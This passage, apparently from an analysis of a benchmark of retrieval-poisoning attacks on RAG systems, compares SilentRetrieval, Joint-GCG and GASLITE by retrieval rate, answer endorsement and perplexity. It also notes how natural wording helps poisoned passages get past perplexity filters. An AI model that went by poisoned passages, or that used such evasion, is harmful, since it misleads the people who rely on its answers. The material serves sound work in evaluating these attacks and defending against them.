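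SilentRetrieval is the strongest attack in this test by retrieval, and Joint-GCG is the strongest by either measure of the answers. Qian also combines the results into one score:

$$\frac{\text{first-ten rate} \times \text{endorsement rate}}{\ln(\text{perplexity} + 1)}$$

SilentRetrieval has a combined score of 1,386 and Joint-GCG 1,008. Without the division, Joint-GCG leads by 5,099 to 4,865, so SilentRetrieval ranks first on the combined score because its wording is more natural. That ranking makes sense if the system filters passages by perplexity, but natural wording makes no difference to an attacker whose target has no such filter.

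A shared test can also disadvantage an attack. In the same study, GASLITE reached the first ten results for 72.1% of known MS MARCO queries on Contriever. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests on the same retriever and collection, it ranked first for every known query they tried. The version in Qian's test had a perplexity of 41 on MS MARCO, close to that of genuine passages, while ordinary GASLITE triggers are strings of mostly unrelated words. Qian probably ran a version restricted to natural wording, which would explain at least part of the 28-point gap.
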